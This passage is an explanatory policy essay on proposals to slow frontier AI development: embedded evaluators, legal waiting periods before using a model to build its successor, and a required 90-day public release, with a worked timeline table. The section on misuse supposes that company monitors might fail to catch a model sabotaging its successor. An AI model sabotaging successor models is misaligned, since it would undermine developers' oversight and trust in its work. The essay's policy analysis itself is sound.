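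By November, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and Amodei wanted a law requiring them at every frontier company. The law would also require public disclosure of serious incidents and a risk assessment whenever a company began training a new frontier model or using it internally. It would let the government block internal training and use as well as releases, avoiding the problem of rules that apply only on release. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports these ideas but expects officials to face disputed judgement calls, because nobody can yet measure the risks well.

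Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a company could use a significantly better new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) suggests that the difference shows how much pressure the company faces from investors and its race with rivals. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the philosopher-mathematician Olle Häggström calculates that six generations of models would bring only 84 days of delay, even if progress stopped completely during each 14-day wait.

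Research doesn't stop during the wait, because a company can keep using its previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, account for this in a simulation and estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland similarly estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

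These delays would give outsiders more time but no information, because a company could use the model for other work throughout the waiting period and never mention it. Patel therefore proposed requiring companies to put a model in public use for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. The AI Futures Project had made a similar suggestion that summer for models close to automating AI research.

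Patel's amendment would give a company a reason to release its model even if it had no rivals to take its customers. In the earlier decision rule, a company without rivals gained 100 a month by releasing its model but lost 200, so it withheld the model. Under the amendment, a company that withheld its model would also lose the model's help in building a successor. If that help was worth more than the net loss of 100 a month from releasing, the company would release the model.

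### One model under each rule

Suppose an American company finishes a frontier model on January 1, 2027, and wants to use it for AI research immediately. The company needs two months to prepare safeguards for public use, but would prefer to wait until July 1 to sell the model. The table shows what would happen under each rule alone. It assumes that embedded evaluators finish their assessment on January 1 and take 64 days to publish, as METR did in 2026.

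| Rule | Who first learns about the model | What the public sees | First use in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | State agencies, around the end of March, if they receive a risk summary | Transparency report and model on July 1 | January 1 |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators, by January 1 | Evaluators' report on March 6, model on July 1 | January 1 |
| Anthropic's 14 days | Nobody before release | Model on July 1 | January 15 |
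| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Nobody before release | Model on July 1 | March 2 to April 1 |
| Patel's amendment, early release | Customers, on March 1 | Model on March 1 | May 30 |
| Patel's amendment, July release | Customers, on July 1 | Model on July 1 | September 29 |

Embedded evaluators would learn the most, and earliest, because they could see what the model was doing inside the company, which customers never could. But the public would depend on them to publish their findings, and Amodei's definition doesn't specify how much they must disclose or when.

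Under Patel's amendment, the company would lose a day of research use for every day it delayed the release, so it would probably release in March instead of July. If it had planned never to sell the model, the other rules would allow that, but the amendment would make it choose between keeping the model secret and using it to build the next one. It could still keep the model secret if it used it only for other work, such as hacking or financial trading.

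The proposals would work better together. Amodei wants to combine the waiting period with embedded evaluators and risk assessments, so the public might learn about a model during the wait even if people couldn't use it.

### Misuse, copying and evasion

Patel answers the worry about misuse by arguing that a company has to solve the problems of public release anyway before it can trust a model to build its successor. If the company's monitors can't catch the model helping a customer make a bioweapon, they can't be relied on to catch it sabotaging the next model.

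This argument is persuasive about monitoring but leaves out a difference between the two settings. A model that faithfully does whatever its user wants could be fairly safe among a few hundred vetted researchers, yet very dangerous among millions of strangers, some of whom want to hurt people. Companies can add safeguards to the public version, and Patel would give them time to do so. But if no safeguard was good enough, the amendment would forbid the researchers from using the model, even though their use might have been acceptable.

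A model could also behave well in public and still be unsafe to use for AI research. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, supports Patel's amendment but doubts that 90 days without trouble would be strong evidence of safety. Customers mostly ask for other things, and few of them could give the model control of a large training run.

Foreign rivals would gain from the amendment too. An American company would have to wait 90 days after release before using its own model to build a better one, while a Chinese company could start distilling the model on the first day. Patel would let models refuse to do frontier AI research, but a rival could still train its own model on the answers to ordinary questions about mathematics or programming. The American lead would shrink most if the rival was already close behind.

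Such refusals could also make the amendment easier to evade. Patel would let Anthropic use Mythos for research once Fable, the same model with stricter safeguards, was on sale. But if selling a restricted version counts as releasing the model, a company might remove many more abilities, limit how long the model can think, or set a price that almost nobody would pay. The public would then technically have access but learn little about what staff could do with their version. A law would have to specify how similar the two versions must be, perhaps by requiring the same weights and giving independent researchers access to the abilities that customers can't use.

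The waiting period has a similar weakness, because Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could improve its internal model in many small steps and argue that none of them was significant. Lifland's estimate of the delay generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. Such a rule would be much harder to enforce when a company retrains its models continuously.

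Regulators would also have to know what a company was using a model for. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that auditors need to recognise when AI is automating AI research. An engineer who asks a model to make a program run faster may be improving a product, the next training run or both. The company's logs could help, but only if someone outside the company can read them and understands the work well enough to judge its purpose. Enforcing a waiting period would therefore probably require embedded evaluators.

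Until a law exists, companies can set their own terms. Häggström complains that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. A developer without close rivals would have less reason to refuse, but it could abandon a voluntary commitment whenever it liked.
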